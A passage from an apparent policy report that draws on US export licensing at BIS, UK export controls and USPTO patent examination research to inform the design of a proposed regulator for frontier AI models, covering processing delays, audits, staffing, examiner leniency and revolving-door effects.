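Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Eastland and Cook reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new regulator would report to the SEC and give AI companies and Wall Street a larger role in setting safety standards. It remained unclear which tests the regulator would require and who would fund it.

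The Council on Foreign Relations article compares companies that pay their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but that the writing of standards be funded only from outside the industry. This would remove one conflict of interest, though companies could still influence the standards through the expertise they hold. The body would also face two problems that FINRA has no experience with. Its early access to every leading US model would make it a target for spies, and some of its findings would be national-security secrets.

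Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency like the FAA with legal power to block unsafe models, TechCentral reported. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* (2026) questions why foreign companies would submit to the body Hassabis proposed, since the only incentive was access to the US market. Market access may be enough for a Chinese company that wants American customers, but it would not stop Americans from downloading a model published abroad.

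OpenAI said on September 15, 2026, that it was working with other leading developers on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the body's planned name. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could not legally stop non-members from releasing models. It could still produce tests for a licensing agency to adopt later, and Anderljung and colleagues had expected legal requirements to develop from voluntary standards in this way.

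## Export licensing: official records, audits and surveys of applicants

None of the proposed AI agencies has decided an application, but BIS decides tens of thousands of export applications a year and reports on them to Congress. Government auditors have examined its files, and two organizations surveyed its applicants in 2026. The results seem to conflict. BIS reported an average of 62 days per application for 2025, while most firms in one survey reported averages of more than 180 days.

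### From classification to decision

An exporter first looks for its product on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character code. The code, destination, buyer and intended use together determine whether the sale needs a license. Exporters who can't work out the code may ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose rules give it 14 days to answer. In fiscal 2023, BIS took 201 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. Exporters typically waited far longer for a classification than for a decision on a license application that year.

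An application then follows the 90-day timetable set out earlier, with nine days for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to do its first review and 30 for the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Under BIS's rules, Energy concentrates on nuclear items, Defense concentrates on national security, regional stability and encryption, and State covers nearly every category plus sanctions. A department can tell BIS that it doesn't need to see certain routine applications. Specialists from several departments also meet in separate groups on missiles, nuclear items, chemical and biological weapons, and imaging satellites.

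The licensing officer mostly checks documents. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) lists the steps. The officer makes sure the form is complete, validates the name and address of every party, and compares the product with its code. The officer also considers whether the stated use is normal in the industry, whether the recipients may lawfully receive the item, and what BIS's enforcement staff recommend. After the other departments reply, a senior officer reviews and countersigns the file. Evaluating an AI model would take experiments as well as paperwork, so an AI agency would probably need more staff time per application than BIS does.

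Few cases reach the formal dispute stage. In fiscal 2023 the interagency committee reviewed 614 applications, less than 2% of the total, and 45 of those went on to the next level.

### Caseload and processing times

BIS processed 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023. It approved 85%, denied 2% and returned 13% without a decision, which it does when a sale doesn't need a license or an application has gaps that BIS can't resolve. The average application took 38 days. U.S. Congress' *United States Code · Title 50* sets a goal of 30 days, but only as a recommendation.

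The low denial rate is weak evidence of how strict BIS is. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, points out that applying takes time and money, so firms rarely apply if they expect a denial. Carpenter and Ting's model of drug approval makes the same prediction about firms with the worst products. Approval was less common for sales to China. Between fiscal 2018 and 2022, BIS approved 17,801 of the 24,048 China applications it decided, or 74%.

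US companies exported $8.5 billion of goods under BIS licenses in fiscal 2023, only 0.4% of all US exports. They exported another $18.2 billion under license exceptions, which let a company ship controlled goods without applying if it meets certain conditions. These exceptions work much like the general permits that ACUS recommends for predictable, low-risk activity, and they greatly reduce the number of applications officers have to review.

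BIS used to process applications faster. Its average time fell from 31 days in 2010 to 23 in 2014, even though the number of applications rose from about 22,000 to 31,000, according to Export Law Blog. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump* reports that in a later year BIS processed 41,446 applications in an average of 26 days. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average of 60 days for 2024 and 62 for 2025, when BIS processed about 30,500 applications, slightly fewer than in 2014. Most of the increase since 2023 therefore happened before the second Trump administration took office.

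Some of the increase may reflect a change in the mix of applications. In 2024 BIS relaxed defense-related license requirements for Australia and the UK. A Commerce official said that applications for the two countries fell by about half in early 2025 (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Seeing Impact of Reduced Licensing Requirements for Australia, UK, Official Says*, 2025). Sales to close allies are probably easy to approve. If BIS had six easy applications that took 20 days each and four hard ones that took 65, the average would be 38 days. If half of the easy ones no longer needed a license, the average would rise to 46 days even though nobody was working more slowly. The real effect would be smaller, since Australia and the UK account for only part of the caseload.

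### The British record

The UK's Export Control Joint Unit, which licenses both military and dual-use goods, publishes figures every quarter. In 2025 it made 10,921 decisions on standard individual licenses, issuing 95% and refusing 5%, according to its *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). These percentages leave out applications that the unit stopped or that turned out not to need a license. BIS's comparable denial rate, which leaves out returned applications, was 1.8% in fiscal 2023. The British unit attributes its recent rise in refusals partly to stricter controls on goods for military users, which now cover China.

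The UK's export licensing unit aims to finish 70% of standard applications within 20 working days and 99% within 60. In 2025, while it was moving to a new computer system, it finished 53% of the applications on the new system within 20 working days and 91% within 60. On the old system, it finished 51% within 20 working days and 72% within 60. It also missed the 20-day target in the two previous years, finishing 60% of applications in time in 2024 and 52% in 2023, according to the government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024*.

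The unit also publishes medians, which are more informative than BIS's averages. In the first quarter of 2026 the median was 16 days on the new system and 18 on the old one. These are probably working days, as in the targets, so a typical applicant waited less than a month. But more than a fifth of applications on the old system took longer than 12 weeks. The median alone is a poor guide to how long a difficult case will take, and an average would hide the difference between typical and slow cases.

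The unit blames its missed targets on more complex dual-use cases, new sanctions and the move to a new computer system. During the move, officers had to run both systems and help exporters learn the new one. Some delay is therefore likely even when nobody has ordered officials to hold applications back. A new agency would have similar problems while it built its systems and trained applicants.

### Audits of BIS's approvals and files

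The Inspector General's office found no improper approvals in a sample of 76 of the 17,801 China licenses. That is reassuring, but the sample was small. If 3% of all the approvals had been improper, a simple random sample of 76 would have included none of them about one time in ten. The result is therefore compatible with several hundred improper approvals over five years, though this estimate is rough because the office weighted its sample.

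The audit was also limited to whether officers had followed the steps listed above, including assessing whether a buyer's stated use was normal for the item. The auditors did not check whether the Chinese military had obtained the goods, so they could miss a buyer who had passed the licensing review with a plausible false story.

BIS inspects buyers, but usually after the goods have shipped. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before deciding on a license. With about 30,500 applications processed in 2025, that is about one advance check for every 565 applications. A check after shipment can expose a dishonest buyer and stop the next shipment. Advance checks stop the 90-day clock, but they are too rare to explain many of the long waits.

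The Inspector General's office was more critical of an exemption. In October 2022 the government restricted exports of advanced chip technology to China but let companies share it without a license with Chinese nationals working in the United States. Officials thought the benefits of access to foreign talent outweighed the risks. BIS relied on the companies to prevent leaks but had no program to check whether their precautions worked. An AI agency that exempted whole categories of low-risk activity would likewise need some inspectors to check companies' precautions.

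In June 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an audit of how BIS works with the other departments. The audit, *Export Controls* (2025), describes a confusing set of computer systems. BIS handles applications on an unclassified system and sends them to the other departments on a classified one. It keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a third site, which few people at Defense and Energy can open. Energy officials told GAO that they don't always know when such a report exists.

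Reviewers have sometimes recommended denial simply to start a formal dispute, because they get more information at that stage. Some of the 614 disputes in fiscal 2023 may therefore have come more from missing information than from disagreement.

Defense officials also said BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses, although the departments had agreed on those conditions after a dispute. BIS acknowledged doing so for five, and said the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or didn't apply to the sale. The Defense officials learned of the changes only when they looked up old licenses as precedents for new ones. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations to give reviewers access to all relevant information and to consult them before changing conditions. If an AI agency made decisions jointly with intelligence or defense officials, it would need one set of files that everyone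 could read and a rule against changing a license after those officials had agreed to it.

### Staff before and after 2025

Export Administration, the part of BIS that reviews applications and writes export rules, had 217 positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024. Between 2013 and 2023, the number of applications BIS processed each year rose 53%, from 24,782 to 37,943. Applications per position therefore rose from about 114 to 174, and many of these employees also do other work.

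BIS as a whole grew from 403 positions to 585 over the 11 years. More than half of the new positions went to an office that deals with foreign technology in US supply chains, and nearly all the rest went to enforcement.

BIS couldn't show GAO how many people it needed. It had last made a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016 and stopped mentioning the plan in its budget requests after fiscal 2017. The employees who had worked on it had since left. BIS officials told GAO that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead. In March 2024 they produced a document calling for more enforcement and technical experts, but they did not give GAO the model behind its numbers.

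Since then the licensing staff has shrunk. In spring 2026 Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of the 218 employees had left (*AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, republished by TTNews). At least 15 licensing officers had gone, and 10 of the 12 most senior jobs in Export Administration had changed hands since the start of 2025. Bloomberg based its estimate on LinkedIn profiles, the agency's website and interviews, and did not subtract new hires. Government personnel data also show a loss of 101 people, or 19%, across BIS since 2024. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and unwilling to change how they worked.

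BIS has been hiring again, but mostly investigators. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS used a budget increase for fiscal 2026 to recruit staff, particularly enforcement agents and overseas officers. For fiscal 2027, BIS requested a total of 1,077 positions, including 290 new special agents. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* found nothing in the request about the license backlog. But according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that Export Administration would also hire engineers and technical experts to help review license applications.

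### Two surveys of exporters

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, surveyed US technology exporters between January and March 2026. Three trade associations for the semiconductor and technology industries distributed the questionnaire. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* draws on 31 usable responses, each from a different company and most completed by senior staff who handle export rules.

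Of the firms that answered the question about review times, 56% reported an average of more than 180 days, including 33% with averages between 300 and 390 days. Only 22% reported an average within the 90-day limit. About three-quarters of those who put a value on their delayed exports gave a figure above $10 million, and more than half of respondents said they had lost business because of delays. Several had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to find out what was happening to their applications, which small companies are less able to afford.

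The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, ran a shorter survey in July 2026 and also received 31 responses. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* reports that 66% of companies had licenses pending for at least three months and 31% for one to two years. Most (56%) remembered comparable licenses taking one to three months before the second Trump administration. Half said their main procedural problem was that BIS had stopped holding most meetings of its technical advisory committees, where companies used to explain new products and markets to officials. An agency that regulates a fast-moving technology needs that source of information, even though companies have their own reasons for supplying it.

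The two surveys are better evidence that very long waits exist than of how common they are, and neither can show how long a typical application takes. Companies with bad experiences had more reason to respond, and both surveys reached them through organizations that want faster licensing. CSIS acknowledges this problem and several others. Two-thirds of its respondents were in the semiconductor industry, and 94% had more than 500 employees. CSIS couldn't check their answers, and one company's claim of $6.5 billion in delayed exports may have covered an entire product line.

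### Why 62 days and 180 days can both be true

| Figures | What they cover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, 2025 | About 30,500 processed applications | 62 days on average |
| Semiconductor Industry Association, first half of 2025 | Members' chip licenses for allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK | 76 days on average |
| CSIS survey, early 2026 | Each firm's own average | Over 180 days at 56% of firms |
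| US-China Business Council survey, July 2026 | Licenses that had been pending | One to two years at 31% of firms |

BIS averages over applications, while the surveys count companies. In the official average, a gun maker that files 200 simple applications counts 200 times and a chip equipment maker that files three difficult ones counts three times, whereas each company counts once in the CSIS survey. In the Business Council survey, a firm that had received a hundred licenses promptly and waited a year for one more would still be among the 31%.

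The products also differ. Firearms and military items such as aircraft parts made up almost half of the applications that BIS processed in fiscal 2023, and it approved 92% of those for military items. Chip exporters file very different applications, and many sell to China. Even in fiscal 2022, China applications took about 77 days on average, compared with 40 for all applications, Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, said in testimony reported by the South China Morning Post. In the CSIS survey, the 20 firms that named China as a main market had a median review time of 210 days, compared with 135 for the seven that did not. Several firms believed BIS was holding finished China cases until its leaders settled their policy.

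BIS's average also leaves out applications it hasn't decided yet. Suppose it receives ten applications, decides eight of them in 40 days each, and still hasn't decided the other two after 300 days. The official average is 40 days. If BIS then decides both, the average jumps to 92. An agency that puts off its hardest cases will therefore look fast until the year it decides them, when it will look slow. Publishing the number and age of pending applications would solve this problem.

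Exporters and officials may also measure different periods. A company counts every day from the date it applies, including days when the 90-day clock is stopped.

### Shortage of staff or deliberate holding

Long waits can mean that an agency has too few people or that its leaders don't want to approve certain applications. Hiring more reviewers would help only in the first case.

The number of applications per person doesn't explain much of the slowdown. Even if Export Administration lost a fifth of its people and replaced none, BIS processed about as many applications per person in 2025 as in fiscal 2023, when applications took an average of 38 days. In the year it handled 41,446 applications, it processed about 190 per position in an average of 26 days. Harder cases and the loss of experienced officers could still have slowed it down. There are also signs of a real shortage. Respondents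 to the CSIS survey complained that applications sat for long periods before BIS assigned an officer, and that it had too few people who understood semiconductors.

There is also strong evidence that BIS held applications deliberately. Lawyers and advisers told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that in February 2025 BIS employees were attributing a pause in licensing to a policy review. Some "urgent" applications could still get through. Bloomberg saw photographs of a procedures document showing that the pause was in effect that March, and a source said it lasted for months. By August, thousands of applications were stalled, according to *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), a Reuters report published by Marine Link. An official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades, though BIS was still approving some licenses, especially for allies.

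Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. His predecessors rarely took part in individual cases, and BIS handles more than a hundred a day. If one person has to clear them all, extra licensing officers will mostly add to the number of cases waiting for that person's review. Kessler told staff in February 2026 that there was no pause. A person familiar with the bureau also denied that closer control by its leaders had caused a backlog, and attributed the drop in processed licenses partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications.

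BIS says it is now stricter with companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. It reports that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for sales to them, and that BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. The drop was intentional, but applicants are still entitled to a decision. A company can appeal a denial or look for another customer, but it can't do either with much confidence while its application is pending.

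BIS's deadlines don't protect applicants from delays, because a company does not automatically get its license if BIS misses the 90-day limit. Automatic approval would be risky for dangerous technologies, since an overworked agency would approve applications it hadn't read. Requiring the agency to explain delays would be safer.

In April 2026, Representatives Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced the *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*. The bill calls for BIS to decide within 90 days of filing and would require it to tell the applicant why if it has not decided after 120 days. BIS would also have to report to Congress each quarter on average and median decision times for each country and type of product, and on the number of applications pending for 90 days or more. In June, Meeks offered the same measure as an amendment to a larger bill (U.S. House of Representatives,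 *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

The most useful part of the bill is a requirement to count pending applications at each stage. If most are waiting for an officer, BIS probably needs more staff. If officers have already signed off, the delay is higher up. Outsiders can't yet make this comparison. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, was still asking BIS how many applications it had received, as opposed to processed.

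Congress is also pressing BIS to be stricter. Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican, introduced a bill that would make denial the default for sensitive technology (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup*, 2026). The two bills are compatible, since an agency can deny applications quickly. But officials who fear criticism for any approval and must justify each denial in writing have a reason to leave applications undecided.

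### Goods that buyers can get elsewhere

The case for denying a license is weaker when buyers can readily get comparable products from countries the agency doesn't control (foreign availability). In the Business Council survey, 82% of companies said their pending licenses covered items with comparable foreign alternatives, and 64% said both Chinese and other foreign suppliers offered them. As few as 11 answers could produce these percentages, so they are only a rough guide. In the CSIS survey, 88% of respondents said foreign competitors made comparable products.

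Exporters have an interest in saying that comparable foreign products are available, and those products may be slower, less reliable or hard to get in quantity. The foreign supplier may also need a license from its own government. When CSIS asked whether foreign competitors faced comparable controls, 43% of respondents said no and 39% said yes. Most of those who knew about allied countries' reviews said they took 60 days or less, so foreign competitors may get licenses faster even where the rules are similar.

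The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered whether buyers could get goods elsewhere. It told Export Compliance Daily (2024) that it had approved sales of exercise equipment, office furniture and simple components to the Chinese company Huawei, which could easily have bought them from others. Such sales partly explain why the Biden administration granted so many approvals for blacklisted companies, and a count of approvals overstates how much sensitive technology those companies received. Reviewing these sales can still be worthwhile, because the government learns who is buying what. BIS (2024) defended its broad rules on Chinese companies partly for this reason, although it acknowledged that they had greatly increased the number of applications.

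Controls work better when other supplier countries adopt them too. The United States and 38 other economies coordinated their restrictions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine. BIS reported that China's main chipmakers scaled back their plans after the United States restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. The claim is plausible for products that few countries can make, though BIS was judging its own policy. By fiscal 2025, BIS was concerned that US controls on chipmaking equipment still didn't match those of allied countries.

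License delays also lose US companies more sales when customers can buy similar equipment elsewhere. A Chinese factory that needs a machine this year won't wait for a US license that may take until next year, and it may stay with the supplier it buys from instead. Of the companies that answered the Business Council's question about losses, 73% said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of license delays. In those cases the customer got its equipment anyway, before BIS had decided whether the sale was dangerous.

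## Patent examination: natural experiments on examiners

Records from BIS can't show whether a different officer would have given an exporter a different answer. Researchers have studied the same question about patent examiners at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), which distributes similar applications among them almost at random. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for up to 20 years, but unlike a license, it isn't required to sell the product. Still, an examiner's job resembles a licensing officer's. Both have limited time to read a technical file from an applicant who knows the subject better than they do, and to look for reasons to refuse.

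### How examiners work

Contractors classify each new application by technology, and officials screen it for national-security secrets. It then goes to one of nine technology centers and, within the center, to an art unit, a group of eight to fifteen examiners who specialize in one kind of invention. A supervisor assigns the application to one examiner in the unit.

The examiner checks four legal requirements, according to GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025). The invention must be of a patentable kind, which excludes laws of nature and abstract ideas. It must be new, it must not be an obvious extension of earlier work, and the application must describe it clearly. To judge whether an invention is new and not obvious, the examiner searches earlier patents and scientific publications, known as prior art. Examiners have an average of about 20 hours per application and spend 40% to 50% of that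 time searching.

The examiner then sends the applicant a first decision, usually a rejection. The applicant can argue against it or rewrite the claims, which define what the patent would cover. The examiner then either allows the patent or issues a "final" rejection. After a final rejection, the applicant can still pay for another round, file a new version, or appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board and then to a federal court.

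The hours an examiner gets for an application depend on the technology and the examiner's seniority. In GAO's example, an examiner gets 16.6 hours for an application about fishing lures and 27.7 for one about satellite communications. A junior examiner gets 30.2 hours for the fishing-lure application.

The USPTO measures examiners' output in credits called counts. A first decision earns 1.25 counts and each later step earns at most 0.5, however much new material the applicant sends. Examiners must meet a quota of counts and can earn bonuses for exceeding it, but they told GAO that they get no similar reward for quality. Some also believed that applicants exploit the system by filing vague claims and rewriting them after the first rejection. One examiner described having four hours to review what was effectively a new application. But USPTO officials told GAO that applicants often don't know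 at first whether an invention will sell, and put more work into the claims once they know.

Junior examiners need a senior colleague's signature on every decision. Senior examiners sign their own, and a supervisor checks at least two decisions per quarter from each examiner, about 6% of the total. For all but junior examiners, the USPTO calculates an error rate by dividing the errors found in these checks by all the decisions the examiner issued, including those nobody checked. If a supervisor checked eight of an examiner's 133 decisions in a year and found errors in all eight, the error rate would be only 6%. GAO found that examiners could pass even with errors in every decision reviewed.

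A separate quality office checks a random sample of decisions. For fiscal 2023, it found that 84% of patents met all four requirements, so roughly one in six should not have been issued in that form. Courts invalidate about 40% of the patents they rule on, but people mostly go to court over doubtful or valuable patents, so that figure is a poor estimate for the rest.

### Backlog and waiting times

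The USPTO had 8,944 examiners at the end of fiscal 2024. Its director, Squires (2026), told Congress that it received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025. The number of applications awaiting a first decision rose from 576,103 in 2020 to 837,928 in January 2025, and the average wait for that decision rose from 14.8 months to 20.5, according to the USPTO's financial report for 2025.

The backlog had since fallen to about 756,000 by August 2026, according to GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (2026). Squires had set a target of about 688,000 for the end of September. Over the same period, the average wait for a final decision rose by 11%. The backlog counts only applications that no examiner has started, so an office can reduce it by concentrating on first decisions while applicants wait longer for later ones. Clearing old cases also raises the average wait, as it would at BIS.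 *The Risks And Rewards Of 3 Patent Review Pilot Programs* (Gass, 2026) reported that the USPTO had more than 1.24 million applications pending in total in June 2026.

GAO doubts that the reduction can continue. The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal 2025. Unless attrition falls, GAO doesn't expect the USPTO to get below 599,000 unexamined applications, its longer-term goal, before 2031. The office has cut training and now requires examiners to meet 100% of their production goals instead of 95%, according to Mondaq's *What Do Policy Changes At The USPTO Mean For Patent Prosecution*. The examiners' union and former officials told GAO that such measures could lower quality and drive more people away.

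AI may ease the pressure. In October 2026, the acting commissioner for patents said that AI agents could help examiners shorten the review process to one year (Graham 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). Examiners complained in 2023 that their AI tools slowed their work, but those tools are a poor guide to what the agents of 2026 can do.

Unlike BIS, the USPTO compensates applicants when it misses a deadline. The law allows the office 14 months for a first decision, four months to reply to each of the applicant's submissions, and three years for a final decision. Each day of delay beyond these limits adds a day to the eventual patent. Crouch (2026) calculated in *PTA Keeps Score* that the average extension rose from about 120 days in mid-2021 to 296 in December 2025. The extensions don't involve automatic approval, and they give outsiders a public measure of delay.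 A dual-use agency could extend late licenses in the same way, but a few extra months at the end would be little help to a company whose product was obsolete by then.

### What random assignment makes it possible to measure

If one examiner grants 80% of applications and another grants 60%, the first may be more lenient or may have received better applications. If chance decides which examiner gets each application, both will receive about the same mix over hundreds of cases, and the 20-point gap must come from the examiners. Economists call this a natural experiment.

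For *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, Lemley and Sampat (2012) interviewed about two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors about how the USPTO assigns applications. Most supervisors assigned them by the last digit of the serial number. A minority gave the oldest waiting application to whichever examiner finished a case first. Nothing in the interviews suggested that supervisors judged an application's merits before assigning it, and they would have had little time to do so.

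Patent applications are not assigned to examiners completely at random. Economists Cesare Righi and Timothy Simcoe found that examiners specialize in particular technologies. But *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann 2018) summarizes their results as showing that examiners do not specialize in applications of high or low value, or in those with long or short claims. Specialization is therefore mainly a problem for studies that compare different examiners, since one may work on a technology in which more inventions deserve patents. It is less of a problem for studies that follow the same examiner through a promotion, or compare how one examiner treats different applicants.

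Examiners differ greatly. *Patent Examiner Statistics*, from Patent Bots, a company that sells data on examiners, gives an average grant rate of 77% within three years of the first decision, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. If the rates followed a bell curve, about a third of applications would go to examiners who grant fewer than 60% or more than 94%. Some of this spread comes from differences between technologies. Lemley and Sampat removed most of those differences by comparing examiners within art units. The art unit alone explained 18% of the variation in how many earlier patents an examiner cited, and adding the examiner's identity raised this to 53%.

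### Experience and grant rates

Lemley and Sampat followed nearly all the original applications filed in January 2001. By June 2008, 9,846 of them had ended in a patent or been abandoned by the applicant, and 2,797 examiners had handled those cases. They used old staff directories to find out how long each examiner had worked at the USPTO.

Examiners in their first two years granted about 66% of applications, while those with eight or more years granted about 77%. The experienced examiners also cited fewer earlier patents, about 4.8 per granted patent compared with 6.6 for the newest examiners. They granted about 24% of their patents without first issuing a rejection, compared with 11% for the newest examiners. This makes it less likely that their higher grant rate simply reflects skill at negotiating acceptable claims, because a patent allowed at the first decision involves no negotiation.

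If similar applications get different decisions, some examiners must be making mistakes, but grant rates don't show which ones. Lemley and Sampat used European Patent Office decisions as an outside check on the 2,761 applications that inventors had also filed there. An American examiner's experience made no difference to the decision when the European office had granted a patent, but when it had refused one, experienced examiners were more likely than less experienced ones to grant it. This suggests that the experienced examiners were too lenient, though Lemley and Sampat were reluctant to treat European decisions as correct, since critics accuse that office of laxity too.

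Data from one month of applications can't distinguish between several explanations. Examiners may become less careful over years of work, the most careful examiners may leave early, or the USPTO may have hired more lenient people in the 1990s. Experienced examiners also tend to hold higher grades, which give them less time for each application.

### Promotions that cut review time

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, separated the effects of time and experience by following the same examiners through their promotions. Each promotion cuts the hours allowed per application by roughly 10% to 15%. An examiner of AI patents gets 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 on the federal pay scale and 23.4 at GS-14. For simple tools, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

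Frakes and Wasserman analyzed almost 1.16 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. The same examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at pay grade GS-14 than at GS-7, or 10.3 points higher after separately accounting for years of experience. Promoted examiners searched less and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner may have to piece together several earlier documents. The applications they granted were also less likely to succeed at the European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application.

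Promotion changes more than the workload, so the added leniency might have another cause. Examiners gain the right to sign their own decisions at the last two steps, but 14.8 of the 18.6 points came before then, while a colleague still had to sign everything. Higher pay is also an unlikely cause, because examiners get raises while staying at the same grade, and their grant rates eventually fell during those years. At GS-14, the grant rate jumped on promotion, but by the ninth year it had fallen more than 5 points from its level just after promotion.

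This changes how we should interpret Lemley and Sampat's result. Experience itself seems to raise grant rates only in the first few years and lower them later, perhaps because examiners learn to write better rejections. Senior examiners' higher grant rate in 2001 probably came from their shorter time allowances and the more lenient habits of people hired in the 1990s. Frakes and Wasserman are less sure about the effect of experience than about the effect of promotion, because they can see the effect of experience clearly only in examiners who stay at one grade for several years.

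Their main result also depends on the assumption that examiners with enough time usually make the right decision. *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?* (Cockburn, Kortum and Stern, 2003) provides some evidence against a link between workload and bad patents. It studied 182 patents whose validity an appeals court had decided between 1997 and 2000, and found no sign that the examiner's experience or workload affected whether the court struck the patent down. But the sample is small, and patents that reach an appeals court are unusual, so the promotion study is stronger evidence.

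The USPTO gave examiners an average of about 9% more time in 2019. Its reviewers found 1,984 faulty decisions in fiscal 2023, down from 2,708 in fiscal 2020, but GAO points out that the office never rigorously tested whether the extra time caused the drop. Examiners still told GAO that they lacked time for a thorough search, and some used vacation days to catch up.

### Examiners who join the firms they reviewed

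Many examiners leave for law firms that file patent applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann matched just over a million applications from 2001 to 2015 with lists of registered patent lawyers and agents, which show where former examiners went to work. Examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for the firms that later hired them than for other firms. The 8.5-point estimate accounts for each examiner's general leniency and each firm's general success in getting patents.

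An examiner may grant a firm more patents because it files good applications, and may later want to work there for the same reason. A firm may also recruit examiners who have treated it well. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at firms that an examiner might have joined but didn't. Among examiners who left, the grant rate was 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer. These examiners were also more lenient toward firms near the colleges where they had studied, while examiners who stayed at the USPTO showed no such pattern. The favoritism toward future employers was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.

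Later patents cited the patents that examiners granted to their future employers 21% to 27% less often than they cited others. If those firms had just filed better applications with these examiners, the resulting patents should have been at least as good as others. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but together with the other tests they are fairly strong evidence that the hope of a job affected decisions.

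The effect on the overall grant rate was small. Only 7% of the applications went to examiners who later joined law firms, and only some of those were filed by the firms that later hired them. Even if all of them had been, an 11.9-point increase would have raised the overall grant rate by less than one percentage point. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't claim that anyone made an explicit deal, and they warn that banning examiners from moving to these firms could keep good people from joining the patent office.

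Future employers can also reward strictness. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research showing that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission tended to hire the agency's tougher lawyers. Earlier studies of bank examiners generally found no favoritism. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reviews research on different agencies and concludes that the effects vary among them.

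For a dual-use agency, the effect would depend on what applicants wanted from former officials. An AI developer might value a tester who had found serious faults in its models, because it needs that skill. It might also value an official who had been easy to deal with. Officials who license frontier models would have only a few large developers to move to, and nearly every case they decided would involve one of them. Favoritism could therefore affect a much larger share of decisions than it does at the USPTO.

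### Rational ignorance

Mark Lemley argued in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001) that hurried examination may be sensible. Most patents never earn money or lead to a lawsuit, so most of the effort of reviewing every application carefully would go to patents that don't matter. Lemley thought it cheaper to examine applications quickly and let courts look closely at the few that people fight over.

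To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 20 extra hours of review at $100 an hour cost $2,000 per application and prevent a bad patent one time in five. If 2% of bad patents ever cause trouble, and each of those costs society $300,000, the extra review prevents an average of $1,200 in harm per application, less than the review costs. If each troublesome patent costs $1 million instead, the review prevents an average of $4,000 in harm and is worthwhile.

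The conclusion is disputed even for patents. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would lower the grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). They repeated Lemley's calculation with their own estimates and concluded that the savings on lawsuits and repeated applications would exceed the cost of the extra examination time. They also proposed limiting how often an applicant can refile the same invention, and changing the USPTO's fees, which give it a financial reason to grant patents.

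Lemley's argument is much weaker when a single wrong approval could be catastrophic. If the same $2,000 of extra review had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of stopping a release that would do $1 billion of damage, it would prevent an average of $100,000 in harm, fifty times its cost. Lemley could also rely on later review, because a court can cancel a bad patent when someone challenges it. A challenge to the release of a pathogen or a downloadable model might come after the damage was done.

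Quick review still makes sense for dual-use applications that could do little harm if approved by mistake. An agency would need to identify these applications before review. The USPTO can't easily identify valuable patents in advance because nobody knows at filing which inventions will sell. Some dangers are easier to recognize than commercial value. An agency can tell that a request to work with a dangerous virus deserves more review time than a request to export office furniture, but it would have more trouble ranking two untested AI models by risk.

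### Reviewers at a dual-use agency

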